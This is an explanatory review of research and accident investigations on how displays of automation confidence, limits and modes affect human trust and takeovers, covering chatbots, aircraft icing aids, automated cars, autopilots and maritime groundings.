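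The machine's score started at 0.925, the underlying language model's result on a general knowledge test. The participants' scores started at 0.658 on average. The software therefore classed all 15 people as under-trusting before they had used the chatbot, although nobody knew how well it would do these tasks. The message for under-trust assures people that the system generally performs well and that they can rely on it, but at this stage that assurance was based on the general knowledge test.

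The thresholds did not work as planned either. Ding and colleagues set the strictest one for the legal tasks because the risks there were highest, but those tasks produced the fewest reactions. The gap exceeded the threshold in 64% of legal steps, compared with 82% of financial steps and 72% overall. A threshold of 0.06 was not strict in practice, because the typical gap was 0.15.

The warnings seem to have achieved little. When a warning appeared without further help from the chatbot, the person's trust score stayed the same in 47 of 64 steps (73%). In comparable steps where the software judged trust to be about right and showed no warning, the score stayed the same in 66%. Corrections to the chatbot's answers narrowed the gap between the person's score and the machine's in all six cases of over-trust, but mainly because the observer recorded each correction as evidence in the machine's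 favour, which raised the machine's score. The narrower gap therefore does not show that people judged the machine more accurately, and in three of the six cases their trust in it rose.

Ding and colleagues report most of these faults, and they intended the study to test the software rather than its users. The study had fifteen participants and an observer who chose when to intervene, so it could not establish how any cue affects trust. It does show that a designer has to make many arbitrary choices before the system can give any cue.

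### Estimating the operator's trust

Any such cue depends on knowing what the operator thinks. Asking is the most direct way to find out, but it interrupts the work, as the pauses in the swarm study did. A model that assigned a new operator to a known group could reduce the number of questions. It would still need some answers to choose the group, and it could be wrong if the operator's responses changed from one session to the next.

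Behaviour is easier to record. In the chatbot study, the participant's decisions to accept or reject answers made up about 85% of the trust score, so it measured reliance more than trust. Reliance and trust can differ. The military aviators tested by Ranes and colleagues switched automation on when they were busy, regardless of how much they said they trusted it. A machine that treated this as rising trust might warn them against over-trust when they most needed help. Trust ratings can also mislead, because they can change more than behaviour does. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies of AI advice. In the only one that deliberately exposed people to errors and measured what they did next, reliance fell less than trust ratings. A machine using those ratings would have overestimated how much more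 careful people had become.

Taylor's dogfight project planned to combine measures of behaviour, heart rate, skin response and eye movements. Ding and colleagues object that heart rate reflects stress, which may have nothing to do with trust. A pilot's heart rate rises in a dogfight whether the autonomous system is winning or losing.

Timing can make an estimate of over-trust wrong even when the measurements are sound. In one legal session, the observer planted a flaw in an answer and the machine's score fell from 0.73 to 0.49. The participant had not yet seen the answer, so their score stayed at 0.88 and the software recorded severe over-trust. One step later, the participant had read the answer and their score fell to 0.65. A cue based on the earlier scores would have corrected the participant for missing an error that was not yet on their screen.

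The harm from a wrong estimate depends on its direction. Suppose an operator succeeds 90% of the time by hand, the machine succeeds 70% of the time, and taking over adds a loss equal to 5% of the loss from a failure, L. Intervening has an expected loss of 0.15L. If the software misclassifies sensible caution as under-trust and persuades the operator to let the machine act, the expected loss doubles to 0.30L. Needless warnings against over-trust usually do less harm, but they can be far more frequent. If people over-trust the machine in 100 of 1,000 decisions, and the software detects 80 of these but also issues needless warnings in 20% of the others, only 31% of its 260 warnings will be justified, which would give operators good reason to stop reading them.

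If the goal is better decisions, the machine may not need to estimate the operator's trust. It could instead show a cue when the operator's choice differs from the one with the smaller expected loss. It would still need good estimates of both success rates.

### When nobody knows whether the machine was right

Experimenters can give instant feedback because they hide the soldier themselves, so they know the right answer. In the HRL study, too, every photograph had a known label. Many operators have no known answer to check the machine against. When a control-room worker shuts down a pump because software predicts that a bearing will fail, nobody finds out whether it would have failed. In a real search, the screen doesn't show a survivor the swarm has missed.

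Operator interventions also reduce the evidence about the machine's performance. If the operator takes over every hard case, the machine's running score will cover only the easy ones and make the machine look better than it is. A display could avoid this by keeping separate scores for easy and hard cases and showing "no recent results" for the hard ones.

Some systems could use the operator's judgement as the correct answer. This is quick, but it penalises a machine that is more accurate than the operator. If a machine is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the operator is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree in only 86% of cases, and the display will show 86% as the machine's score. The observer in Ding and colleagues' study had a similar role, because the polarity and severity of each event in the machine's record were that observer's opinion.

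A slower method is to check a random sample thoroughly. If investigators establish the truth in 100 randomly chosen cases and the machine was right in 90, its reliability is probably within about six percentage points of 90%. That is accurate enough for a reliability figure given in advance, but the method is too slow to reveal that the machine began to fail ten minutes ago.

The estimate can be hard to produce even in tasks where results arrive quickly. Taylor's team found the chance of winning a dogfight difficult to compute, and noted that an estimate had to be reliable to be useful. The autonomy also reassessed the fight several times a second, so the display had to change slowly enough for pilots to follow. Pilots found the indicator of their tactical situation useful, and some asked to see it only when they were on the defensive.

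Forsey-Smerek's *Situational Cueing for Trust Calibration in Automated Systems* tested cues that appear when the environment or type of task changes in a way that should alter how far the operator trusts the machine. The cues require neither a verdict on each case nor a measurement of the operator's trust. For example, a drone could warn its operator as soon as fog arrives that its camera performs worse in fog, before it makes a mistake. The camera must already have been tested in fog, so the method cannot help with unforeseen conditions. The 64 participants generally found the cues helpful but not necessary, and rated them less favorably when they appeared too often. Problems in running the experiment prevented a conclusion about whether the cues improved trust calibration.

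## Simulator studies with pilots, drivers and control-room operators

Pilots flying into ice have to act on a diagnosis they can barely check. Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane can each cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling the nose up and retracting the flaps. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of 386 airline pilots named visual checks as their main way of detecting ice, although pilots cannot see some surfaces, including the tailplane.

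### An icing aid that shows its changing confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave thirty instructor pilots a decision aid for detecting and handling icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other fifteen saw its changing confidence level.

The pilots who saw the changing figure had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The comparison group saw an average reliability figure, so the experiment measures the added effect of a case-by-case figure. Most of the laboratory experiments instead compared giving participants a display with giving them no information, or compared one format with another.

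The reversals may explain why confidence information worked so well here. Chen and colleagues warned that an operator can override a machine that is wrong and still make the wrong correction. Icing has only two main diagnoses, so a pilot who begins to doubt one can try the other. A chemical plant operator who learns that the software's confidence is low may have twenty alternatives to consider, and so may gain much less from knowing it.

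The comparison group estimated the aid's accuracy less well, even though they knew its overall reliability from the start. Perhaps the failures they experienced influenced them more than the figure did. The other group had a simpler task, since they could average the confidence figures they had seen, so their better estimates are weaker evidence of improved judgement than their flying is.

### When the advice is wrong

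Bragg and colleagues report an earlier experiment in the same research programme, in which 27 commercial pilots each flew twenty approaches: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Some pilots had no aid. Others had a status display, which showed where the ice was, or a command display, which recommended a response. The information was right 70% of the time.

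Pilots without an aid stalled 30% of the time, compared with 18% for pilots given accurate information and 89% for those given inaccurate information. Wrong advice therefore raised the stall rate about five times as much as right advice lowered it. If the aid's 70% reliability applied equally to every kind of icing, pilots with the aid would have stalled 39% of the time overall, more often than pilots without it. To break even, the aid would have had to be right about 83% of the time, well above the 70% break-even point that Wickens and Dixon estimated from their pooled experiments.

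The same figures give a rough estimate of a confidence display's value, assuming that pilots who disregard the advice perform as well as pilots who never received it.

| How pilots use an aid that is right 70% of the time | Stalls per 100 icing encounters |
|---|---|
| They ignore it | 30 |
| They use it as the pilots in the experiment did | 39 |
| They set aside all the wrong advice and none of the right | 22 |
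| They set aside two-thirds of the wrong advice and a tenth of the right | 28 |

The last row shows that a confidence figure that exposed two-thirds of the aid's errors, with few needless doubts, would leave pilots only slightly better off than with no aid. Most of the remaining harm comes from the ten cases where the aid is wrong and the display gives no reason to doubt it. A high figure in those cases might even make pilots persist with the wrong recovery for longer.

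When the displays were wrong, pilots flew worse with either one than with no aid, but they made fewer errors with the status display than with the command display. Bragg and colleagues suggest using command displays for emergencies that leave no time to think, and status displays where a wrong action would be very serious or the pilot has longer to decide. This agrees with the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which the drawbacks of automation appeared most likely once the machine began choosing actions. An icing stall can be both urgent and very serious, so the advice does not settle which display to fit.

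### Cars that show how uncertain they are

Drivers of highly automated cars face a similar decision with much less training. The car drives itself and the driver may do something else, but the driver has to take over when the car reaches its limits. A common measure of how well drivers take over is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or course.

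Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a driving simulator to test a display of a schematic face with an uncertain expression. Drivers who saw it had a longer time to collision when the automation failed. They also understood the situation better and knew more about the automation's fallibility.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars instead of one symbol. According to *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019), drivers who saw the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks than drivers without them, yet took over faster when they had to. A useful confidence figure should have this effect, letting operators give less attention when the machine needs no help and more when it does.

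Kunze and colleagues then examined the drawbacks of such a display. In a stationary simulator, 34 participants searched for targets on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for twenty minutes. Fog reduced visibility from over a kilometre to about 90 metres. One group saw a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The panel also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate went up. Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

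| Average result at the takeover | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time until the driver first steered, braked or accelerated | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the third was not. Drivers with the heartbeat made safer and smoother takeovers but did not react measurably sooner. They probably knew more about the traffic around them when the request came. They spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road in the last 40 seconds before the request than in the 40 seconds before that, while the other group's attention hardly changed. The drivers with the heartbeat also answered more questions correctly when the researchers froze the simulation and asked what was happening on the road.

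Despite these gains, drivers with the heartbeat rated the task as significantly more effortful and completed fewer searches, even in clear air. Before the takeover, they spent 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat. At 70 mph, that amounts to more than 220 metres of road every minute. Participants particularly disliked repeatedly checking for changes. The red flash should have made this unnecessary, but drivers looking down at a tablet can easily miss a flash on the instrument panel, whereas they would have heard a sound.

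The experiment does not show that seven levels, or a continuous heartbeat, work better than a single symbol, because no group used a simpler display. Kunze and colleagues see a benefit in finer detail because drivers behaved differently at low, medium and high uncertainty. The only failure came when the display was at its maximum, rather than when the heartbeat was calm, so a driver who followed the display would have been ready.

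All the drivers could see the fog through the windscreen, yet those without the heartbeat trusted the car as much in thick fog as in clear air. Another possible explanation is that they didn't realise fog affects the car's sensors. If so, a sentence of instruction before the drive, or a single message when the fog arrived, might have achieved much of the benefit without the constant checking. Forsey-Smerek's situational cues use the same idea.

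Other designers have tried to reduce the checking by moving the information. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) examines three designs that show the car's uncertainty on a head-up display, in the driver's forward view, where the driver is also doing another task. The designs aim to bring the driver's gaze back to the road. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, thirty drivers heard nothing, a spoken status update, or an update with a suggested action. The information increased trust and improved performance on the side task. A spoken message leaves the eyes free, which may be why the result differs from the heartbeat result. But better side-task performance is a gain only if drivers can still take over, as Helldin's drivers could.

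### Showing how close the automation is to its limits

Drivers can also judge the automation by how close it is to its limits instead of by its confidence. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but its braking force is limited. Seppelt and Lee (2007), in *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible*, designed a graphic whose shape changed continuously with the gap to the car ahead, the closing speed and the time to collision. In traffic, drivers with the graphic switched off the cruise control before it reached its limit more often than drivers without the graphic. When the car ahead braked harder than the system could, drivers with the graphic responded faster and more consistently, and none of them crashed.

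A graphic that continuously shows drivers how close the system is to its limit is a useful alternative to a probability, because drivers can learn what brings the system towards that limit. The same graphic also helped people keep a steadier distance when they drove by hand. Seppelt and Lee concluded that continuous information was a promising alternative to a warning that sounds only when a crash is imminent. In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* (2019), they compared continuous feedback with separate warnings and again favoured continuous feedback.

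Their graphic works best for limits that a designer can state in advance. A braking limit is a fixed number, and the gap to the car ahead is easy to measure. If dirt on the radar causes the system to lose the car ahead, the graphic may look reassuring because it uses data from the same radar. The driver needs a separate indication that the sensor has stopped working.

### Looking at the danger without acting

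The displays in these studies are meant at least partly to make drivers look at the road, but looking may not be enough to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 people supervise highly reliable automation while driving real cars on a test track. After thirty minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

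With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%. The figure also combines results for two objects that drivers might treat differently, since someone who sees a bag may think it harmless. But even 19% is a lot of drivers to hit something in plain view.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because the car had handled everything for half an hour and they naturally expected it to handle this too. The researchers prefer automation that does not depend on the driver, or a design that makes it unmistakable that the driver has to share control.

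The result shows that drivers can pay attention without understanding what the automation will do. A system that monitors drivers' eyes would not have detected this problem, and a mode display would have shown, correctly, that the automation was on. A confidence display could have helped only if the car's confidence had fallen, which might not have happened if the system had filtered out the object. A display of what the car has detected might help more, because a driver who saw a stationary car ahead but an empty lane on the screen would have evidence that the automation was about to fail. The driver would still have to compare the two in a few seconds, and neither this study nor the simulator experiments tested whether people can do that.

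### Pilots and autopilot modes

An airliner's autopilot has many modes and can behave very differently from one to another. In one mode it climbs at a fixed rate and lets the speed fall if the engines cannot keep up. In another it holds the speed and lets the rate of climb vary. The cockpit displays the name of the current mode, but a pilot has to notice it and know what it implies.

In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II*, Sarter and Woods (1994) tested how well experienced airline pilots tracked and understood the modes of a flight management system. The pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 through a scenario with tasks and events chosen to probe their knowledge of the system. They managed routine tasks well. Under time pressure and in unusual situations, however, many lost track of the active mode or showed gaps in their understanding of how the modes worked, which an examiner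 watching only a normal flight would have missed.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eye movements of Boeing 747 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots paid far more attention to basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, than to the display of the automation's modes. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Some looked at the label for a new mode without working out what the aircraft would do next, much as Victor's drivers looked at the object ahead without seeing the need to act.

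Mode displays are therefore less dependable than theory suggests, because pilots can miss a small label that changes silently or fail to work out what it implies. To make changes more noticeable, Bragg and colleagues drew on work by Nikolic and Sarter and gave their icing display a strip that extends across the pilot's forward view and can surround the affected instrument. They also report promising results from a simulator test, with 24 pilots, of cues that vibrate against the skin and leave the eyes and ears free. Neither device helps pilots who notice a change but do not understand the mode. Those pilots need training, fewer modes, or a display that shows the predicted flight path instead of the mode's name.

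These experiments matter in large part because confusion about modes has caused accidents. They also show how often competent pilots lose track of a mode on flights where nothing bad follows, which an accident cannot show.

### Showing what the machine is doing and why

Transparent displays show more than the current mode. Many of the tests followed the model by Chen and colleagues, which has levels for actions, reasons and predictions. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people direct several unmanned vehicles with help from software that recommended a preferred plan and a reserve plan for each mission. The preferred plan was wrong in three missions out of eight, because the software lacked information that the operator had.

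Each participant used three displays that revealed progressively more of the software's reasoning and predictions. Participants made better choices when the display showed more. They did not work more slowly or report a higher workload, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found both effects. Trust also rose, but the software was wrong equally often with every display, so the better choices are stronger evidence that transparency helped. Participants could apparently see which facts the software had considered, and so could spot plans that ignored something they knew.

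van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed the evidence more widely. From 1,714 search results they arrived at 17 experiments. Nine concerned military tasks, two each concerned cars, civil aviation and civil defence, and nuclear power and robotics had one apiece. Eight of the 17 used the model by Chen and colleagues.

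Overall, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to the machine's proposals or supervised machines they could redirect. This conclusion does not extend to people who only monitored. One possible explanation is that people with no decision to make have little use for the machine's reasons, and that reading them takes attention away from noticing trouble.

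Two earlier reviews summarised by van de Merwe and colleagues, each covering five experiments, drew more cautious conclusions. One found that more transparency did not consistently improve performance, and that pupil size in one study suggested greater mental effort. The other found that researchers had interpreted the model's levels differently, so displays supposedly at the same level contained different information, and experiments on the same level may not have tested the same thing.

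Mixed results are hard to interpret in all these reviews. The 2022 review, for example, records each result as an improvement, a decline or no effect, but not the size of the effect. If a display helps but each experiment is so small that it has only a 50% chance of detecting the benefit, about half the experiments will report no effect. A mixed table of results could therefore come from a display that always helps a little just as easily as from one that helps only in some jobs.

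*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* sums up the research on advice in similar terms. Transparency usually helps people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, and most studies find that it speeds up decisions or has no effect on decision time. But some studies found no benefit, and one found that people used the advice less accurately because they became more inclined to agree with it. Dzindolet's students reacted similarly to an explanation.

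A nuclear plant's control room is a harder test than a single recommendation because many automatic systems act at once. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), in *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle*, studied licensed operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. They found benefits, but these varied with the kind of automation and how the display presented it. This supports their doubt that results from simple tasks apply to complex workplaces. Van de Merwe and colleagues reached the related conclusion that it matters whether designers add the extra information to the display operators already use or put it somewhere else. An operator with dozens of screens to watch will probably not go looking for an explanation.

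### Trust, workload and better interventions

In five of these experiments, displays that showed a machine's uncertainty or reasons led people to intervene or choose better. The displays raised trust in some cases and lowered it in others.

| Experiment | Trust | Intervention or choice |
|---|---|---|
| McGuirl and Sarter | Closer estimates of the aid's accuracy | Fewer stalls |
| Beller and colleagues | Higher | Longer time to collision |
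| Helldin and colleagues | Lower | Faster takeovers |
| Kunze and colleagues | Rose and fell with visibility | Longer time to collision |
| Mercado and colleagues | Higher | More correct choices |

A designer choosing among the three car displays by average trust would have preferred the uncertain face and rejected the seven bars, although both made takeovers safer. Average trust depends on how people interpret a display of uncertainty. Some may value the warning, while others may learn for the first time that the car can fail. Only the ratings that Kunze and colleagues collected during the drive can show whether trust followed the car's capability, and those ratings came from a single question about how far the driver trusted the car at that moment to drive safely.

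Those repeated ratings also help clarify the weak link between trust and reliance that Patton and Wickens found across people. In the fog experiment, drivers completed about 0.6 more searches per minute for each ten-point increase in trust, and trust was lower when they glanced at the road and instruments more often. This pattern is consistent with changes in a driver's own trust affecting where they looked. But looking could also have affected trust, since a driver who looks up and sees thick fog has reason to trust the car less.

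In these studies, a display's effect on workload depended on what it replaced. The heartbeat made the drivers' task harder because they had to check it as well as the road and the tablet. Mercado's participants had to judge each plan anyway, and the extra information may have saved them from working out the reasons themselves. Before fitting a display, a designer can ask what operators currently do to get the same information. If they do nothing, the display is likely to add work.

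### What simulators leave out

Simulated displays often use more accurate information than real ones could. The heartbeat in the fog experiment followed the visibility the researchers had programmed, so it always matched the fog. A real car would have to estimate the visibility and its effect on the sensors. In computer tests, the icing researchers' neural network estimated the severity of ice very accurately, but mainly because it had near-perfect measurements of the forces on the control surfaces, which a real aircraft might not supply. The researchers also found that a long downdraught can reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice, so a display might show a pilot high confidence in an ice diagnosis when the wing is clean.

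Hazards and failures are also much more common in a simulator than in real operation, as they were in the laboratory experiments. In the first icing experiment, sixteen of twenty approaches involved ice, so pilots were always ready for it. Kunze and colleagues staged only one failure during the main drive, but participants had just completed 30 to 40 minutes of practice drives with several emergencies. Even the test-track drivers had gone only half an hour without a failure.

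The machine in a simulator may also do things that a sensible design would avoid. At 70 mph with 90 metres of visibility, a stopped vehicle comes into view less than three seconds before impact. The simulated car sent its takeover request seven seconds before impact, so a driver who looked up at once and kept the same speed would not have seen the vehicle for about four seconds. The heartbeat made the takeover safer, but a cautious driver or a well-designed car would have slowed down in the fog, which might have made the takeover unnecessary.

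Simulators, like the laboratory tasks, put nobody in danger. The test track adds some risk because it uses real cars and obstacles, but drivers there also know that researchers are watching and may be more careful than usual.

Novelty may matter most for displays. Almost everyone in these studies was using the display for the first time, and even the two simulator studies Kraus et al. designed to track developing trust covered only early use. Kunze and colleagues cite Large and colleagues (2017), who found that drivers missed changes in a visual uncertainty display when they monitored it for a prolonged period. Kunze and colleagues doubt that drivers would keep up the effort if the car went on performing safely. A driver who glances at the heartbeat display throughout a twenty-minute experiment may hardly look at it after a month of commuting, and would then lack both the habit of watching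 the road and the warning meant to replace it.

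## Accident investigations: what the display told the operator

Losing track of an autopilot's mode has put ships aground and contributed to a fatal air crash. Investigators can often use recorders, voice recordings and interviews to compare what a display showed with what the operators believed. In some accidents, the display did not show the state that mattered. In others it did, but the operators did not notice it or did not understand what it meant. Operators have also understood what a machine was doing but trusted it too much. Several accidents involve more than one of these failures.

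### State not shown

The New Zealand ferry Aratere ran aground on 21 June 2024, minutes after leaving Picton for Wellington with 48 people on board. No one was injured. Three weeks earlier the ship had returned to service with its old autopilot and a new steering control system, which carries commands from the bridge to the rudders. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Passenger and freight ferry Aratere, Grounding, Titoki Bay, Picton, 21 June 2024* (2026) describes how a master on refresher training pressed the autopilot's "execute" button, expecting a programmed turn of 3 degrees to the right. The ship had passed the waypoint for that turn 36 seconds earlier, a few seconds before the crew engaged the autopilot. The autopilot had locked on to the next programmed turn, of 34 degrees, and steered the ship towards the shore.

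The crew could have seen this mistake on a screen. An image of the electronic chart from about that time shows the next course, the radius of the turn and a line predicting the ship's path. The master in command noticed the turn on the chart after 31 seconds and told the sailor at the wheel to steer hard left.

The sailor pressed the takeover button and turned the wheel, but the autopilot kept control of the rudders. Another officer pressed the same button, and the master tried to take control from a different console. On the new system, a console could normally take control only if its rudder command was within 2 degrees of the autopilot's. Holding the button at the wheel for five seconds would have forced the transfer. The crew knew neither rule, and the consoles did not clearly show that mismatched rudder commands were blocking the transfer.

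The crew's good habit of lining up the controls before transferring them had helped to hide the problem. It meant that transfers had usually worked during the 83 crossings since the ship's return, although some crew members remembered one that had not. In an emergency, however, people turn the wheel away from the danger, which makes the two commands differ more. The bridge also had two small levers that bypassed the consoles. The crew used them 64 seconds after the master noticed the turn, and the ship was aground 44 seconds later.

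The commission found no evidence that mechanical failure contributed. The ferry's operator had treated the new system as equivalent to the old one and not compared how the two worked in use. Training consisted of a five-minute handover from the manufacturer's technician to one master, who passed on what they had understood. The commission also criticised the crew's briefing and unclear division of roles. According to Radio New Zealand's *Crews had 'clear knowledge gap' on Aratere ferry ahead of grounding* (2026), the ferry's owner, KiwiRail, pleaded guilty to workplace safety charges and was fined $375,000.

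In July 2025 another transfer went wrong on the Aratere when one rudder passed to manual control and the other stayed with the autopilot. The crew abandoned their approach to a narrow channel. The manufacturer then widened the permitted mismatch from 2 to 15 degrees and added the system's status to the console screen. The wider limit might not have been enough in 2024. If the autopilot was still applying its initial 9 degrees of right rudder, the modified system would have accepted a wheel set straight ahead but not one turned hard left. A message explaining why the takeover had failed would have helped in either case.

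Drivers can also encounter limits that their display doesn't show. In January 2025 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, upgraded its investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some motorways. The investigation followed fatal crashes into stationary vehicles. The regulator reported that, to prevent needless braking, the software did not respond at 62 mph and above to stationary objects it detected at long range. A panel showing that hands-free driving is on would be correct, but it would not warn the driver that the car might not brake for a stopped vehicle.

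### State shown but not noticed

HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy survey ship, hit a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 and later sank. Everyone on board survived. The ship steered with azimuth thrusters, propellers on pods that rotate to push the ship in different directions. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* report reconstructed the timeline below from the ship's recorder.

| Time | Event |
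|---|---|
| About 18:13:08 | The ship goes into autopilot on a heading towards the reef |
| 18:14:47 | The officer in charge tries to turn right, but the thrusters keep to the heading |
| 18:15:20 | An alarm starts on the electronic chart, and nobody is heard to comment on it |
| 18:16:43 | The officer orders the thrusters astern at 80% power, but their actual angle does not match the order |
| 18:17:00 | Power reaches 100%, with both thrusters still pushing the ship forwards |
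| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengages the autopilot and regains full control |

The ship had been moving at about 6 knots. The record suggests that the ship responded to the officer's power commands but not to the steering commands, so the attempt to stop it drove it onto the reef faster.

The crew believed, with some reason, that the thruster controls had failed. A thruster defect had delayed the ship's departure from New Zealand, and about a minute before the failed turn, the officer and his supervisor had been discussing drills for machinery breakdowns. A mismatch between the ordered and actual angles also looks much the same whether a thruster has failed or the autopilot is steering. But according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released*, the standard procedure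 for a thruster failure should have prompted the crew to check that the ship was under manual control. That check would have revealed the real problem despite their mistaken diagnosis.

The inquiry attributed the grounding directly to a series of human errors. It also identified twelve contributing factors, including inadequate training, poor risk management and a supervisor who did not adequately understand how the ship operated. gCaptain's *Autopilot Oversight* includes a photograph of the bridge showing where the autopilot button and thruster controls are, but their location alone does not establish how obvious it was that the autopilot was on. The crew probably failed to notice a state that the bridge displayed, but this is not certain because the inquiry's main conclusions concern the missed check.

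In September 2004, twenty years before its grounding, the Aratere nearly had a similar accident. It failed to make a programmed turn while in automatic steering, and the bridge team had to turn it by hand to avoid hitting the side of a channel at full speed. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission titled its report *Passenger freight ferry, "Aratere," loss of mode awareness leading to near grounding* and listed the adequacy of training in the bridge's integrated systems among the safety issues.

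The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice when its autopilot stopped receiving satellite positions. The ship left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. Within an hour, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its heading and speed, so it misses sideways drift from wind and current. The receiver chirped for about a second and displayed "DR" in small type on its screen. The autopilot continued to use the estimated position as if it were accurate.

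About 34 hours later the ship grounded near Nantucket, roughly 17 miles from where the officers believed it was. The error had grown by only about half a mile an hour. The officers plotted the ship's position regularly, but from the same receiver, so the plots seemed to confirm that the ship was on course. They did not check the receiver against the ship's separate radio-navigation system. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the officers had relied too much on the automated bridge. It also blamed the cruise line's training and the design of the bridge system.

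In July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying wanted to descend but had selected a mode that made the aircraft start climbing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engine levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, into a mode in which it no longer controlled the aircraft's speed. The pilots' display labelled this mode "HOLD", but the pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would still keep the speed from falling too low.

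The cockpit display showed "HOLD", and the airspeed was on the main instruments throughout. The crew were aiming for 137 knots, but the speed fell to about 103. The NTSB found that the crew had managed the descent badly, unintentionally switched off automatic speed control and monitored their speed inadequately. It named the complexity of the automation, and shortcomings in Boeing's documentation and the airline's training, as contributing factors. Reading "HOLD" would not have helped a pilot who took it to mean that the system was holding the speed. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens also found in the simulator that pilots could read a display without understanding what it meant.

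### State understood but the machine trusted too far

Ten days before a Patriot battery shot down the Navy F/A-18 in Iraq, another destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence reported in a 2004 summary of its inquiry that the classification rules were very broad because they covered many kinds of missile from around the world. The aircraft's identification equipment gave no reply, probably because of a fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and lacked the communications link that would have given them a wider picture of the aircraft in the area.

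The operators understood what the system was reporting, but the published summary mentions no measure of how certain the classification was. An aircraft that barely met the classification rules could therefore have looked as threatening as a typical anti-radiation missile. In 2005 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and found that its operators were trained to trust the software. It recommended giving them more involvement and control.

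An invented example shows what the missing figure might have shown the crew. Suppose a battery tracks 10,000 friendly aircraft for every hostile missile, and its software recognises every missile but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. Ten of every eleven missiles it reports will be friendly aircraft, so each report has only about a 9% chance of being right. A crew that saw "9%" beside the missile symbol would have a strong reason to ask for confirmation before firing.

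In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator's job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response for one second because the designers wanted to avoid reacting to false alarms.

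The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber for doing too little to counter complacency. Over-reliance and a missing display both contributed to the crash. The operator knew that the car was driving itself, but no display showed her that the software was having difficulty classifying what was ahead. At about 44 mph, the car would cover 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, roughly twice the distance an alert driver would have needed to stop.

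Ordinary drivers also rely too much on cars they know can fail. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. The agency found that many drivers who crashed had not been paying enough attention, and that the system did too little to keep them engaged. Autopilot was visibly on in these cars, so a clearer mode display would not have corrected drivers' expectations of it.

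### What a threshold or live feedback could have changed

The judgements in the table are inferences from the accident records. No investigator tested these remedies on the crews involved.

| Accident | Could a threshold have helped? | Could live feedback have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| **Aratere, failed takeover** | No, because the steering system was working as configured | Yes, by giving the reason for the failed takeover |
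| **Manawanui** | Only if the alarm named the autopilot | Yes, by warning anyone who moved the controls that the autopilot was on |
| **Royal Majesty** | Yes, on the uncertainty of the position | Yes, by comparing the two navigation systems |
| **Asiana 214** | Yes, on airspeed | The airspeed was already on display |
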